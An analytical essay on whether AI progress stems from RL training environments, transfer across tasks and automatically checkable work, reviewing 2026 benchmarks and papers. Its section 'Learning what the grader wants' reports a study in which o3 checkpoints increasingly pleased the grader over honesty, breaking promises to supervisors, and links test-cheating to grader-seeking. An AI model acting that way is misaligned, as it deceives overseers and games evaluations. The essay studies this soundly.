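*EdgeBench* (2026), from the Chinese company ByteDance, is more encouraging. It gives models at least 12 hours to work on a hard task, with feedback along the way. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 points out of 100 in one continuous run. When it had to start over every two hours, the best of its six attempts averaged 36.1. Some of that difference may come from losing half-finished work, since each restart also wiped the model's files. In a separate comparison, increasing the context from 200,000 to a million tokens added four to six points.

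ByteDance picked 18 tasks on which models made similar first attempts, then measured how much each model improved its work in two hours. The improvement grew about eightfold between a model released in September 2025 and one released in April 2026, and ByteDance estimates that it doubles roughly every three months. This growth is what one would expect if training were teaching models to learn, but the test measured improvement on a single piece of work, and an employer also wants a worker to do better on the next one.

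*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests AI systems on 120 sequences of five assignments, drawn from 89 professional roles, with later assignments building on earlier ones. In one sequence, an engineer reviews bug fixes for a computer chip, then tests them, adapts them and writes a notice for customers. The best system, Opus 5 running in Anthropic's Claude Code, passed 47.7% of the assignments and finished 23.3% of the sequences, even with feedback and a second try after each failure.

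Those poor scores don't show that the system failed to learn. It had to pass each assignment to reach the next, and passing meant meeting every requirement, of which there were about 27 per assignment on average. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would finish 24% of the sequences (0.75⁵) and pass 46% of the assignments overall, close to what Opus 5 did. So Opus 5 may have learned nothing along the way, or enough to keep up as the assignments got harder. *Continual Learning Exam* proposes a helpful comparison with an agent whose memory is reset before each sequence, but reports no results from one.

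### How much of a job is local

A model with a long context can already use local knowledge that somebody has written down, such as the rule about Turkey. It may be able to pick up some of the rest from a few examples, as with the biologist's dots. People gain the remaining knowledge, such as which salesperson's forecasts are always too high, only by doing a job for months and seeing what goes wrong. Patel can be right about the next few years only if most jobs require a lot of this knowledge, and Amodei only if they require little of it or models can gather it in notes.

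Patel gives some evidence against his own view. He argues that missing skills, not slow adoption, limit the use of AI, and he quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled and experienced immigrants fit into a new economy immediately. If so, many jobs must require little enough local knowledge that a capable newcomer can pick it up quickly. Patel could reply that people pick it up quickly because they are such good learners, and that models still aren't.

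Researchers could measure how much of a job depends on knowing a particular company by comparing experienced professionals in their first week there with the same people six months later. If newcomers were only slower, a model that never gained this knowledge could still replace many workers, because it works fast and costs little. But the model's speed wouldn't help if newcomers made mistakes they couldn't notice, such as reporting uncorrected March figures.

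## Do models improve on tasks outside their training environments?

Mechanize, Greenblatt and Patel disagree partly about transfer, which is improvement on tasks or environments that were not in the training set. Without transfer, a lab would need an environment for every job it wanted to automate, and Patel would be right to see purchases of environments as a bad sign. But a moderate collection of environments could prepare a model for many jobs that nobody has simulated if transfer is strong. Several 2026 experiments measured transfer, though mostly in models much smaller than the best ones.

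### Attempts, tasks and environments

A developer who wants to train more on the spreadsheet copy can have the model attempt the pivot table more often, write new tasks for the same copy, or build a different application. In *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) object to calling all three "environment scaling". They count an environment as new only if it changes the rules the model experiences: which actions it can take, what those actions do, what it can see or what feedback it gets. Rewriting the spreadsheet copy's code without changing its behavior doesn't create a new environment. They argue that more attempts and more tasks mostly make a model better within one set of rules, and that only new rules teach it to adapt.

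Their work is a position paper. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) quantified the same distinction in *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. They used RL to train open models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters (weights), varying the number of environments, tasks or attempts while holding the other two fixed. In the main experiment, the models solved mathematics problems with a Python tool. The number of environments ranged from 8 to 256, tasks from 320 to 10,240, and attempts at each task in a given environment from 1 to 32.

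Those environments were all versions of the Python tool. One keeps variables between steps, another clears them, and a third cuts off output after 200 characters. A new mathematics problem counts as a new task, and a new random seed counts as neither a new task nor a new environment.

Every run that varied the number of environments or tasks had the same amount of training, about two million attempts and 1,000 updates. Each environment appeared 32,000 times when there were 8 of them and 1,000 times when there were 256. Any benefit from the extra environments therefore came from their variety.

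### What a doubling does

He and colleagues measure failure as a loss, *L* = −log(success rate). The loss is zero for a model that always succeeds, about 0.69 for one that succeeds half the time, and 1.61 for one that succeeds 20% of the time. Leaving out a correction for how the ingredients interact, their formula is

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × (tasks)^−0.26 + *B* × (environments)^−0.41 + *C* × (attempts)^−0.11

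*L*∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited data, and *A*, *B* and *C* are constants. Each of the other three terms is the part of the loss that shrinks with more of one ingredient. The exponents are for the 8-billion-parameter model. Doubling the number of environments multiplies their term by 2^−0.41, or about 0.75, which cuts that part of the loss by about a quarter.

| What doubles | Exponent | Reducible loss left after doubling | Increase needed to halve it |
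|---|---|---|---|
| Environments | 0.41 | 75% | 5.4 times |
| Tasks | 0.26 | 84% | 14 times |
| Attempts per task | 0.11 | 93% | about 550 times |

The last figure is far outside the 32-fold range of the main runs, but it shows that repeating attempts helps little. Environments ranked first, tasks second and attempts third in all 21 combinations of model, training algorithm and type of work the researchers tried. When they gave every run the same number of tokens, the exponent for attempts fell further, to 0.08.

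The paper claims only the order of the exponents and warns that their exact values may not hold elsewhere. A smaller set of runs, used to choose settings for the main experiment, supports that caution, because the differences between adding environments, tasks and attempts nearly vanish. Three doublings of environments, from 64 to 512, raised the success rate from 28.1% to 31.5%. Three doublings of tasks added 3.3 points, and three doublings of attempts added 2.6. By my arithmetic, the published constants would have raised the success rate to about 40% with 512 environments, so the 0.41 is hard to reconcile with these runs.

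He and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on the exact exponents, training the 14-billion-parameter model three times on the same budget. When nearly all of the budget went to repeated attempts, which they describe as common practice, the model succeeded 42.9% of the time. Treating all data as interchangeable gave 47.3%, and dividing the budget according to the fitted formula gave 51.3%. They estimate that the best division was worth up to 1.7 times as much compute.

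### Why new applications matter most

The mathematics runs had only one underlying application, so the 0.41 measures the value of varying a single tool. For coding, office-style apps and websites, He and colleagues could also vary the number of "worlds" (repositories, apps or sites, each with its own contents). They replaced variants of one world with new worlds while keeping compute constant and the total at 64 environments.

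| Type of work | 1 world, 64 variants | 4 worlds, 16 variants each | 8 worlds, 8 variants each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 18.0% | 25.2% | 26.1% |
| Apps | 28.1% | 35.6% | 36.5% |
| Websites | 24.0% | 31.3% | not tested |

This result is the best evidence in the paper because readers can see it without fitting a curve. The fitted exponents are 0.44 for worlds and 0.28 for variants, so new variants help about as much as new tasks, and new worlds help more. The gains also shrink quickly. In coding, successive doublings of the number of repositories added 4.4, 2.8 and 0.9 points. Eight repositories is a tiny collection, so the exponent is weak evidence of what would happen with ten thousand.

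The coding tests used repositories that were absent from training. Some tasks in the app tests required at least one app the model had never used. The website tests used new tasks on the same five sites as in training, so they are weaker evidence of transfer.

Training in new environments probably helps because narrow habits fail there. A model trained in only one spreadsheet program can succeed by clicking where the pivot-table button always is. That fails in a second program, but searching the menus works in both, so training in both reinforces searching. Another attempt in the first program mostly gives a better estimate of which attempts were good, and the model may already have learned that.

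The same reasoning explains why extra tasks add little when environments are few. The thousandth task in one spreadsheet copy uses the same menus as the first hundred. When He and colleagues varied tasks and environments together, adding tasks produced almost no gain until the model had a reasonable number of environments. Buyers of simulated workplaces can lower the cost per task by spreading the price of a $300,000 copy of Slack over hundreds of tasks, but this gives the model the kind of practice that transfers least.

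Price can still reverse the ranking. In these experiments, a generated variant of an environment cost $4.10 and a generated task cost $0.18. The two have similar exponents outside mathematics, so tasks were the better buy. New worlds were the best buy only up to roughly $40 each, and a simple website copy costs $20,000. That threshold applies to small models trained on small budgets and would presumably be much higher for a lab that spends billions on compute.

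The coding result also raises a problem for Zhang and colleagues' definition. A new repository with the same editor and test program changes the code the model works on but arguably not the rules, so Zhang and colleagues might count it as a new starting point for tasks. Yet new repositories helped most in coding, so a developer who counted only changes in the rules could miss some of the most useful variety.

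### When generated data starts to harm

If models are to build environments for their successors, it matters how much machine-generated data a training run can use before performance drops much. He et al. mixed machine-generated and real data in different proportions to find the ratio at which the model did 5% worse than with real data alone.

That happened at 9.4 generated environments for each real one (about 90% generated), 3.4 generated tasks for each real one (77%) and 1.4 generated attempts for each real one (58%). Smaller amounts helped, and the best mixtures had about 2.4 generated environments, 1.1 generated tasks or 0.4 generated attempts for each real one.

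The likely reason is that broken environments are easy to detect, because the program crashes or returns an error, and the builder can discard them. Generated tasks get a weaker check, on whether a grader can score the result, and may still be unrealistic or oddly easy. Attempts that a model generates for its own training get the weakest check, since they repeat the model's existing habits and mistakes. Consistent with this, generated attempts drifted away from real ones fastest as their share grew, and generated environments drifted most slowly.

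These limits come from one 8-billion-parameter model working on mathematics and code, with a 32-billion-parameter model generating the data. A better generator or stricter checks would probably raise them. The result is mildly encouraging for the self-building loop, because models can apparently supply a larger share of the environments than of any other part. It doesn't show that a model can invent a convincing workplace with staff who hold their own opinions.

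### A hundred thousand generated office tasks

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WorkFactory*, tried generated data on office work at a much larger scale. They had models produce 112,686 tasks across 612 occupations from lists of occupations, descriptions of professional skills and real documents found online. In one task, the model is given a demand forecast and several quotations for shipping cartons, and must work out what each supplier would cost over several years and recommend one to the buyer.

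Generated files often contradict each other or leave something out, so the software tested the tasks by having a model attempt them. For example, if the model reported that it couldn't finish because one supplier's quotation lacked a freight charge, a second model added the charge (15 cents a carton) without doing the comparison itself. The software allowed up to three rounds of repair and then dropped any task that still couldn't be finished.

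A strong open model, GLM-5.3, then did every task, and three smaller models learned to imitate it through supervised fine-tuning, with no RL. The main test was GDPval-AA, in which a judging model compares finished pieces of professional work and the results are converted to Elo ratings. One of the smaller models, with 35 billion parameters, rose from 879 to 1565, while GLM-5.3 scored 1646. Under the usual Elo formula, that rise means a judge would prefer the model's work after training to its work before training about 98% of the time. The other two models improved by similar amounts, and all three also did better on three other office benchmarks.

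Zeng and colleagues compared the training tasks with the test tasks and found no copies or shared files, so the test tasks were new. However, the teacher had worked in the same two agent programs that later ran the tests, so the students had trained with the same tools and submission format. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the experiment shows transfer to new tasks but provides little evidence about new environments.

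Some of the improvement seems to come from learning to work in those agent programs. Before training, the 35-billion-parameter model stopped after an average of 25 steps. After training on 2,000 tasks it averaged 163 steps, and after 110,000 tasks it averaged 86 and made fewer errors when running code. The first 5,000 tasks produced 447 of the 686 points gained, while going from 75,000 to 110,000 added 13. A model that mainly learned to keep going and to open files correctly would show the same large early jump and little improvement afterwards. Testing the model in an unfamiliar agent program would show how much of the gain was professional skill.

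The teacher also made a large difference. When Zeng and colleagues trained the student on demonstrations of the same subset of 30,000 tasks, it reached 1248 points with a weaker teacher and 1483 with GLM-5.3.

The experiment also partly answers a question Greenblatt left open, about how much harm flawed environments do. About a third of the tasks generated by the simplest method had files that contradicted each other, and a quarter required results that the model couldn't derive from the files. A student trained on 5,000 tasks from this method still reached 1245. Better planning and repairs raised that to 1326, so fixing the flaws added 81 points to a gain of 366. Flaws may do more harm in RL, though, because a model that learns from its own scores can exploit a bad grader, while these students only copied a competent teacher.

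### Familiar and unfamiliar applications

Microsoft Research tested transfer in simulated applications that a model operates through a web browser. *Echoverse* (Pandya, Gupta and colleagues) describes ten full applications, including an email program, a bank, a health-records system and a site for booking lodgings. Two more collections each give practice with one type of control, either date pickers or search filters, in hundreds of designs. The grader checks the application's database, so a model can't pass by reporting a booking it didn't make.

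A model with 9 billion parameters was trained to imitate GPT-5.4's 21,009 successful attempts at the tasks. Its average score rose from 36.5% to 67.1%, compared with 80.7% for GPT-5.4. Unlike the untrained models in *WorkFactory*, it already had some practice at operating a browser before the first measurement, so the gain excludes the most basic skills.

Twelve of the 14 sets of test tasks in that average used applications or control designs the model had trained on. The other two used types of date picker and filter panel that were absent from training. Separating the two groups and adding results from two benchmarks of real websites gives a better measure of transfer.

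| Where the model was tested | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications and controls (12 sets) | 34.5% | 67.0% |
| New types of date picker | 34.0% | 52.0% |
| New types of filter panel | 62.8% | 84.1% |
| Real websites, WebVoyager | 66.5% | 71.5% |
| Real websites, Online-Mind2Web | 40.5% | 43.4% |

The gains shrink as tasks become less like the training environments, from 32 points in familiar applications to about 20 on new designs of a familiar control and 3 to 5 on real websites. Without a service that gets around websites' blocks on bots, the gains on real sites were 5 and 8 points. The two website benchmarks aren't quite a fair test of the training, because they mostly involve finding information, while the simulated applications mostly involve logging in and changing records. Training on a close copy of an application seems to help with the original.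 When Pandya and colleagues added the simulated code-hosting site to a smaller training mix, the score on the real GitHub rose from 58.5% to 63.4%.

One result suggests that the model also learned something broader. Training on date pickers alone raised the score on unfamiliar filter panels from 62.8% to 82.1%, nearly as much as training on filters themselves, which raised it to 84.1%. The model may have learned to check whether a click had any effect, or to read the page more carefully before submitting. This is evidence that developers don't have to teach every skill separately, at least when the skills are as closely related as using two parts of a web form.

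Increasing the number of training attempts from 6,400 to about 20,000 in the same applications kept improving scores inside them. It hardly helped on real websites, where the WebVoyager score rose from 54.8% to 55.6% and the Online-Mind2Web score fell from 40.1% to 37.2%. Adding applications, however, kept raising WebVoyager scores. This agrees with He and colleagues' ranking of variety above repetition, although the training method and the type of work were different.

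Pandya and colleagues also warn that poor applications can be worse than none. They built a shallow and a deep copy of each of two websites, trained models on the copies, and tested them on the real sites. On the recipe site Allrecipes, training on the shallow copy lowered the score from 80% to 75%, while training on the deep copy, whose tasks had several dependent steps, raised it from 80% to 85%. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, the shallow copy made no difference and the deep copy raised the score from 48% to 65%. Each test had only a few dozen tasks, so a 5-point change is one or two tasks, and only the gain on Hugging Face is sizeable. The Hugging Face result fits the complaint from Barber and Denain's interviewees that many website copies are useless for training.

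The experiments partly support Mechanize's founders, since variety helped more than volume wherever researchers compared the two. But none showed anything close to the jump the founders expect by analogy with GPT-3. Each doubling of variety brought a moderate gain, and the gains usually shrank. That is closer to the gradual progress Greenblatt expects, though eight repositories or twelve applications may be far too few to reveal a jump if one exists.

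### Learning what the grader wants

A model could carry an ability to guess what graders check from one environment to another, as well as skill at the work. Every training environment and every benchmark has a grader, so a model that got better at guessing would score higher on unfamiliar tests even if its work were no better.

Researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research looked for this tendency in versions of o3 saved at different points of one RL run (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). The run aimed to raise capabilities and included no safety training, so these versions were not the product that OpenAI released. The tendency was hard to detect because a model that wants to please its grader behaves just like one that wants to please its developer whenever the grader and developer want the same thing.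 The researchers also couldn't just tell the model that the two disagreed, because it might disbelieve them or recognise a test.

The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders value honesty. They trained a second copy on documents in which the two are reversed. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The difference in their behavior shows whether the model follows what it believes the grader rewards or what it believes OpenAI's leaders value.

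Late in the run, the model broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Earlier in the run, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Late in the run, the model also often explained its choice in its written reasoning.

The same pattern appeared with harmless questions of programming style, such as which of two ways to write a list. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leaders. When the invented documents set users against leaders instead, its choices changed little during training. This makes it less likely that the later model was just better at following whatever it had read. However, the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others, and the researchers tested only coding environments.

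They also found that cheating and grader-pleasing occur together. On this kind of measure, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sided with the grader by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests did so by 86 points. Training in an environment that rewards cheating may therefore give a model a general tendency to please graders, as well as a way to cheat in that environment.

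In theory, varied training could strengthen the tendency to follow the grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues point out that this strategy scores well in many different environments. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy mathematical model to argue that more varied RL makes the strategy more likely to emerge. Variety gives a trick that works in only one environment fewer chances to be reinforced, without affecting a strategy that works in all of them. In a hypothetical training run with 10,000 updates spread evenly across 10 environments, the trick has 1,000 chances to be reinforced. With 1,000 environments, it has 10, while the general strategy still has 10,000.

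In the essay's toy model, thinking about reward can start out rare and still dominate by the end of training if there is enough variety. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

Checking one's own work and reading instructions carefully are also useful in every environment, so varied training should strengthen these habits too. This may be why varied training transferred best in He and colleagues' experiments. The theory gives reason to expect training to favor good general habits over bad ones only where a grader can tell them apart.

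The o3 results don't test the prediction about variety, because the early and late versions differed in how much training they received. Repeating He and colleagues' experiment and measuring grader-pleasing at each number of environments could test it. Until then, part of the gain on any unfamiliar benchmark could come from the model getting better at predicting what the grader rewards. Database checks like those in *Echoverse* leave less room for this than a judging model that reads a report, because they test whether a booking is actually in the database.

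### From small models to frontier ones

Across the model sizes that He and colleagues tested, the benefit of varied environments didn't shrink as models grew. In the mathematics runs, the exponent for environments was 0.38 at 4 billion parameters, 0.41 at 8 billion and 0.43 at 14 billion, which is flat or slightly rising given the margins of error. The leading models are probably far larger, and He and colleagues say their results may not hold at that scale.

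Frontier models also start with far more practice. The formula predicts the same proportional gain each time the number of worlds doubles, but each doubling costs more than the last. Going from 8 worlds to 16 takes only 8 new ones, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 takes 10,000, which would cost $200 million if each cost as much as a simple website copy. A lab at that stage might do better to improve the environments it has.

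The two imitation experiments are harder to apply to the best models. Their students learned from stronger models and scored below them on average, so they show how a small model can catch up with few resources. The developer of the best model has no stronger teacher to copy. Its model is also unlikely to give up after 25 steps, so it can't gain the easy early points that made up most of the improvement in *WorkFactory*.

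The RL results are more relevant to frontier models than the imitation results because RL doesn't need a stronger teacher. After the imitation stage in *Echoverse*, Pandya and colleagues trained their model further by RL in five of the applications. Its score on 125 tasks left out of training rose from 58.8% to 68.0%, or by about 11 or 12 tasks. Those tasks were in the same five applications, so the run shows that RL can improve on imitation but not that the improvement carries over to other applications. The only evidence here that RL gains carry over to unfamiliar software is from He and colleagues' coding and app tests, in which the best models still failed more than 60% of the time.

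Højmark and colleagues used a frontier lab's model, but they measured whose wishes it followed, not how well it performed. A lab could fill this gap by training copies of one large model on a tenth, a half and nine-tenths of its existing environments, giving each copy the same total amount of training, and testing them all on applications that none had seen. Since the lab already owns the environments, the main cost would be compute.

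## Have gains been faster where answers can be checked automatically?

If practice in environments drives capability gains, models should have improved fastest at work that a program can easily grade, because developers can build the most training tasks for it. Code and competition mathematics are the clearest examples, while choosing a research question is among the hardest tasks to grade this way. But if skills learned from code transferred well to other work, progress would have sped up everywhere. Faster gains in easily graded work would therefore suggest that environments matter and that transfer is limited, while a similar speed-up across all work could mean either that transfer is strong or that environments matter little.

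### Epoch AI's search for a speed-up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a change of pace in four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and a measure Epoch AI built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write small machine-learning programs, which are scored on how accurately they classify data.

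Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, representing a constant pace. Another used separate lines for reasoning models (which, like o1, write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer) and all other models. A third was a line that could break once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five bent upwards, and the most extreme reached infinity on a finite date.

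A flexible curve can match past scores closely and still predict badly, so Epoch AI tested the curves on later data. It fitted each curve to the early models, measured the error of its predictions for the next six months, added one more data point and repeated the process. It also dropped data points to see whether a different curve would then perform best. Four ways of choosing which models to include led to the same broad conclusions.

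On every measure except WeirdML, the two separate lines predicted best. Reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the bending curves predicted about as well as the two lines, so progress clearly sped up, but it is unclear which curve it now follows. The cause is also unclear from the timing, because heavier use of RL, longer reasoning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of each other.

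These three results are less independent than they look. The general index includes many mathematics and coding benchmarks, and it has closely tracked METR's horizon. METR's measure may also exaggerate part of the speed-up, because Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch between two and 30 minutes. According to Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, Claude's horizon rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to about an hour and a half a year later, and to 12 hours a year after that. That is a doubling every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. The easy stretch may explain why the first year was so fast. But the second year's growth was all above 30 minutes, and the horizon still doubled faster than METR's earlier rate of once every seven months.

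A larger limitation is that all four measures use tasks with automatic or near-automatic scoring. The study found a speed-up on these tasks but did not measure progress on work that is hard to check. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to such work.

### The exception, WeirdML

WeirdML is as easy to score as any coding test, so it can't stand in for hard-to-check work. It differs from the other measures in that a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such conditions, which could be why a single straight line still fits the scores best.

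If automatic grading were enough for rapid progress, progress on WeirdML should have sped up along with the rest. Its steady trend fits the view that models improve fastest in settings like the ones they practiced in, which labs have to build first. That would be evidence that environments matter, and it would also support Patel's complaint that models need separate practice on each kind of work.

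The evidence is weak because Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. Detecting a speed-up requires knowing the earlier pace, which is hard to estimate from a short record. If models appear at a steady rate and their scores are equally noisy, the uncertainty in a slope is inversely proportional to the length of the record to the power of 1.5. The general index goes back to March 2022, about two and a half years before o1, so one year of data would leave the earlier slope about four times as uncertain (2.5^1.5). If the longer record gave the earlier pace to within 20%, the shorter one would give it only to within about 80%, and a doubling of the pace would be hard to tell from no change.

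A steady trend can also be fast. In an early 2026 estimate that converted WeirdML scores into time horizons, the horizons doubled about every five months, which is not far from METR's recent pace. WeirdML's trend may look steady because it lacks data from the slower years.

### Months of work on large software projects

Ryan Greenblatt compared kinds of work more directly, though less formally, in the April 2026 Redwood Research essay on massive software tasks. He estimated that, as of March, the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that take few resources to check and don't need ideas missing from the internet. The estimate assumes that the models can spend about as much on computing as a person would cost for the same work.

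That was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and he thought a gap of well over 100 times was plausible. He had previously expected a gap of about four times. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. He thought the horizon on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies was a half to a third as long as on METR's. His figures imply a gap of 40 to 60 times between software that is easy to check and the ordinary work of an AI company.

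Greenblatt based these estimates partly on projects he ran himself, using software that coordinated several AI agents. Two of the projects would have taken people between 3 and 30 years. On each, the agents completed what looked to him like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but left bugs and missing features. In the other they seemed likely to produce something impressive but mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code was low quality in both. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

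He hasn't said what the projects were, so nobody else can repeat them, and he judged the results himself. His estimates of months of work are rough, but an error of a factor of two or three wouldn't close a 20-fold gap.

He found that models did especially well at writing replacements for existing programs. In 2025, Mechanize had proposed training models on this kind of task. One would expect strong results if labs had followed that advice, but they haven't disclosed enough about their training to confirm that they did.

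Models' judgment was much weaker. Greenblatt wrote that they have quite bad "taste" in many fields, meaning they often make poor decisions when the right choice isn't obvious, and that their taste was improving substantially more slowly than their general ability to act as agents. When he had agents carry out small AI safety projects, poor judgment was the biggest obstacle. They could still complete fairly straightforward pieces that would take a person a day to a few weeks, often by making up for bad choices with a lot of extra low-value work.

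One explanation he offers is that taste comes mostly from pretraining, or from RL in the relevant field, and doesn't transfer well between fields. He thinks pretraining progress is perhaps two to three times slower than overall progress. If he is right, taste should improve slowly in fields where labs lack good environments.

### Checks during training and checks during work

A check that is easy to run can help a lab train a model, either as a grader for RL or as a score for comparing methods. It can also help the model do the work after training, because the model can write tests, run them, see what failed and try again. Greenblatt thinks he had underestimated the combined effect of these two advantages.

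An experiment with small models shows the training advantage of verifiable tasks. *J-Zero* (2026) compares two ways for pretrained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to train on problems they generate themselves. An older method, R-Zero, rewards the answer that most attempts agree on. It raised average scores on verifiable tasks by 4.7 points for the smaller model and 4.3 for the larger, but scores on open-ended tasks by only 3.1 and 2.3. Majority voting is of little use for open-ended tasks such as writing a business letter, because good letters can be worded very differently. The newer method also trains a judge, and it raised open-ended scores by 11.2 and 10.2 points, more than its gains on verifiable tasks (9.5 and 7.9).

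So progress in a field can be slow because the available grader is bad, and a better grader may remove most of the disadvantage. But points on different benchmarks aren't equivalent. The largest gain was on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instruction-following in which a judging model compares answers. A pretrained model has a lot of room for easy improvement on that test, and a model trained with a judge may partly have learned to produce answers that judging models rate highly.

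Automatic checks help a model during a task by letting it catch its mistakes. Suppose a project has 200 steps, a model gets each one right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the project. The model succeeds 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it can run tests that catch nine out of ten mistakes, and it fixes the ones they catch, its uncorrected error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1% and it succeeds 82% of the time. The longest project it can finish at least half the time grows from about 69 steps to about 690, with no change in its first-attempt accuracy on each step.

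In this example, catching 95% of mistakes would lengthen the horizon 20-fold, which is about the gap Greenblatt estimated. Catching 97.5% would double the horizon, and catching 98.75% would double it again, so each doubling takes half as much improvement as the last. A model that caught every mistake could work on a project of any length. This is why he thinks horizons on easily checked software have begun to grow faster than exponentially.

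Developers can sometimes grade answers that a model can't check. In a quiz on obscure facts, for example, the developer has an answer key, but a model without the key can't tell whether it remembered correctly. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) measured how much results improve when a model reviews proposed answers and rejects bad ones. The benefit was larger for mathematics problems, Sudoku and 3SAT (a type of logic puzzle) than for tasks where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as finding it. Models that were better at a task didn't necessarily gain more from checking their own answers.

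The pivot table of revenue by region falls between these cases. In training, a grader can compare it with a reference solution that leaves out returns. At work, the model has no reference solution, so it can check that the regional totals add up but not whether the sales director wanted returns left out.

Greenblatt thinks the gap between tasks a model can check for itself and tasks only the developer can check is much larger than the gap between tasks only the developer can check and tasks that are hard for anyone to check. If so, most of the advantage in large software projects comes from the model testing its work as it goes, and the results are weaker evidence that training environments are powerful than they first seem. The benefits of testing and training do overlap, because a model may have learned from RL to write tests and to keep working after a failure.

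Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving several generations of models the same software projects, with and without permission to run code. WeirdML is a little like the restricted version, because its limit of five attempts leaves little room for trial and error. Its steady trend could mean either that labs hadn't trained models for such conditions, or that newer models had become better at testing their work but had little chance to do so there.

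### Small steps and commercial choices

Large software projects are also easy to split up, since many consist of hundreds of separate features that a programmer can add and test one at a time. Greenblatt treats this as partly distinct from how easily the work can be checked. Programs that run across many computers or are built around difficult algorithms are much harder to build piece by piece, even when good tests exist.

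One of his experiments supports the distinction. He gave the agents a hard AI research task that was easy to check, but on which other people had already made most of the easy improvements. The agents made a few days' to just over a week's progress, compared with 3 to 12 months in the software projects. They mostly made small adjustments and struggled to find good ideas or decide which to pursue. A person would also have found it harder to make progress on that task, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that easy checking helps much less when a project depends on a few good ideas.

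Agents' success rates can also vary widely within one company's technical work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Programmers can usually test inference code, so whether a test is available can't explain the whole difference.

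METR also compared time horizons across fields and found similar exponential growth in most of them, but very different lengths. In an early version of the comparison, horizons for operating a computer through its screen were about a hundredth of those in other fields. Most of the benchmarks had answer keys or automatic graders, so the comparison is weak evidence about hard-to-check work. It does show that a field can be far behind others even when its tasks are easy to grade.

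The labs' commercial priorities could also explain why progress in coding sped up. Customers pay well for coding models, and the labs use them for their own research, so labs would have put staff, data and compute into coding even if it had been harder to grade. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs like office work because it is both valuable and measurable, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each reason matters.

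Code and mathematics are both valuable to the labs and easy to check, so they can't show which property explains faster gains. Fields with only one of these properties would be more useful comparisons. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not named, even though labs probably didn't train on it. This suggests that some reasoning skill transfers to fields that labs aren't targeting. Business advice is valuable but hard to grade. If models' gains there had sped up as much as in code, that would favor the commercial explanation, but no long-running measure of them exists.

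The same article gives two possible explanations for why scores on most benchmarks rise together. Labs may work on each field separately and make sure that every new model improves in all of them, for example by buying training data for each. Or the scores may all depend on one general ability, somewhat like IQ in people. A field without good graders or commercial interest could fall far behind if labs work on each field separately, but if there is a general ability, it should keep rising with the rest, though from a lower level.

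### Progress below the pass mark

Hard-to-check skills may also be improving steadily without anyone noticing, because people judge the results only as usable or unusable. If an expert rejects the research ideas from every generation of models, the expert sees no progress, even when each set of ideas is better than the last.

One researcher tested this by asking twelve OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the experiment, a small neural network classifies a handwritten digit from only six pixels. Two programs take turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one to support the correct digit and the other to support a wrong one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct version and counted how many each model met in three attempts.

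Nearly every attempt before GPT-5 failed when judged only on whether the whole experiment worked, so the ability seemed to appear all at once. But the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders in the code for the hardest parts. One of o1's attempts was the first to contain a proper search procedure and debate. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote versions that looked mostly right but had subtle mistakes, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. All three of GPT-5.6's attempts succeeded.

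A strict pass mark produces this pattern even when progress is smooth. If a model has an independent 70% chance of meeting each of 14 requirements, it meets all of them less than 1% of the time. At 90% the figure is 23%, and at 98% it is 75%. Someone who checks only whether the experiment worked would see little of the improvement from 70% to 90%.

The researcher also argues that the task would have looked impossible to train on in 2023, because the attempts were so far from correct that a grader could hardly have told better ones from worse ones. On this view, whether a task seems easy to check depends partly on how good the models are. That is plausible, and it resembles the problem in RL when every attempt in a group fails.

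But the test covers only one task, and reproducing a published experiment is mostly programming. Later models may also have seen more discussion of the paper during pretraining. The result shows that a pass mark can hide progress, but not that progress is hidden in skills such as choosing a good research question, which nobody can grade against a similar list of 14 requirements.

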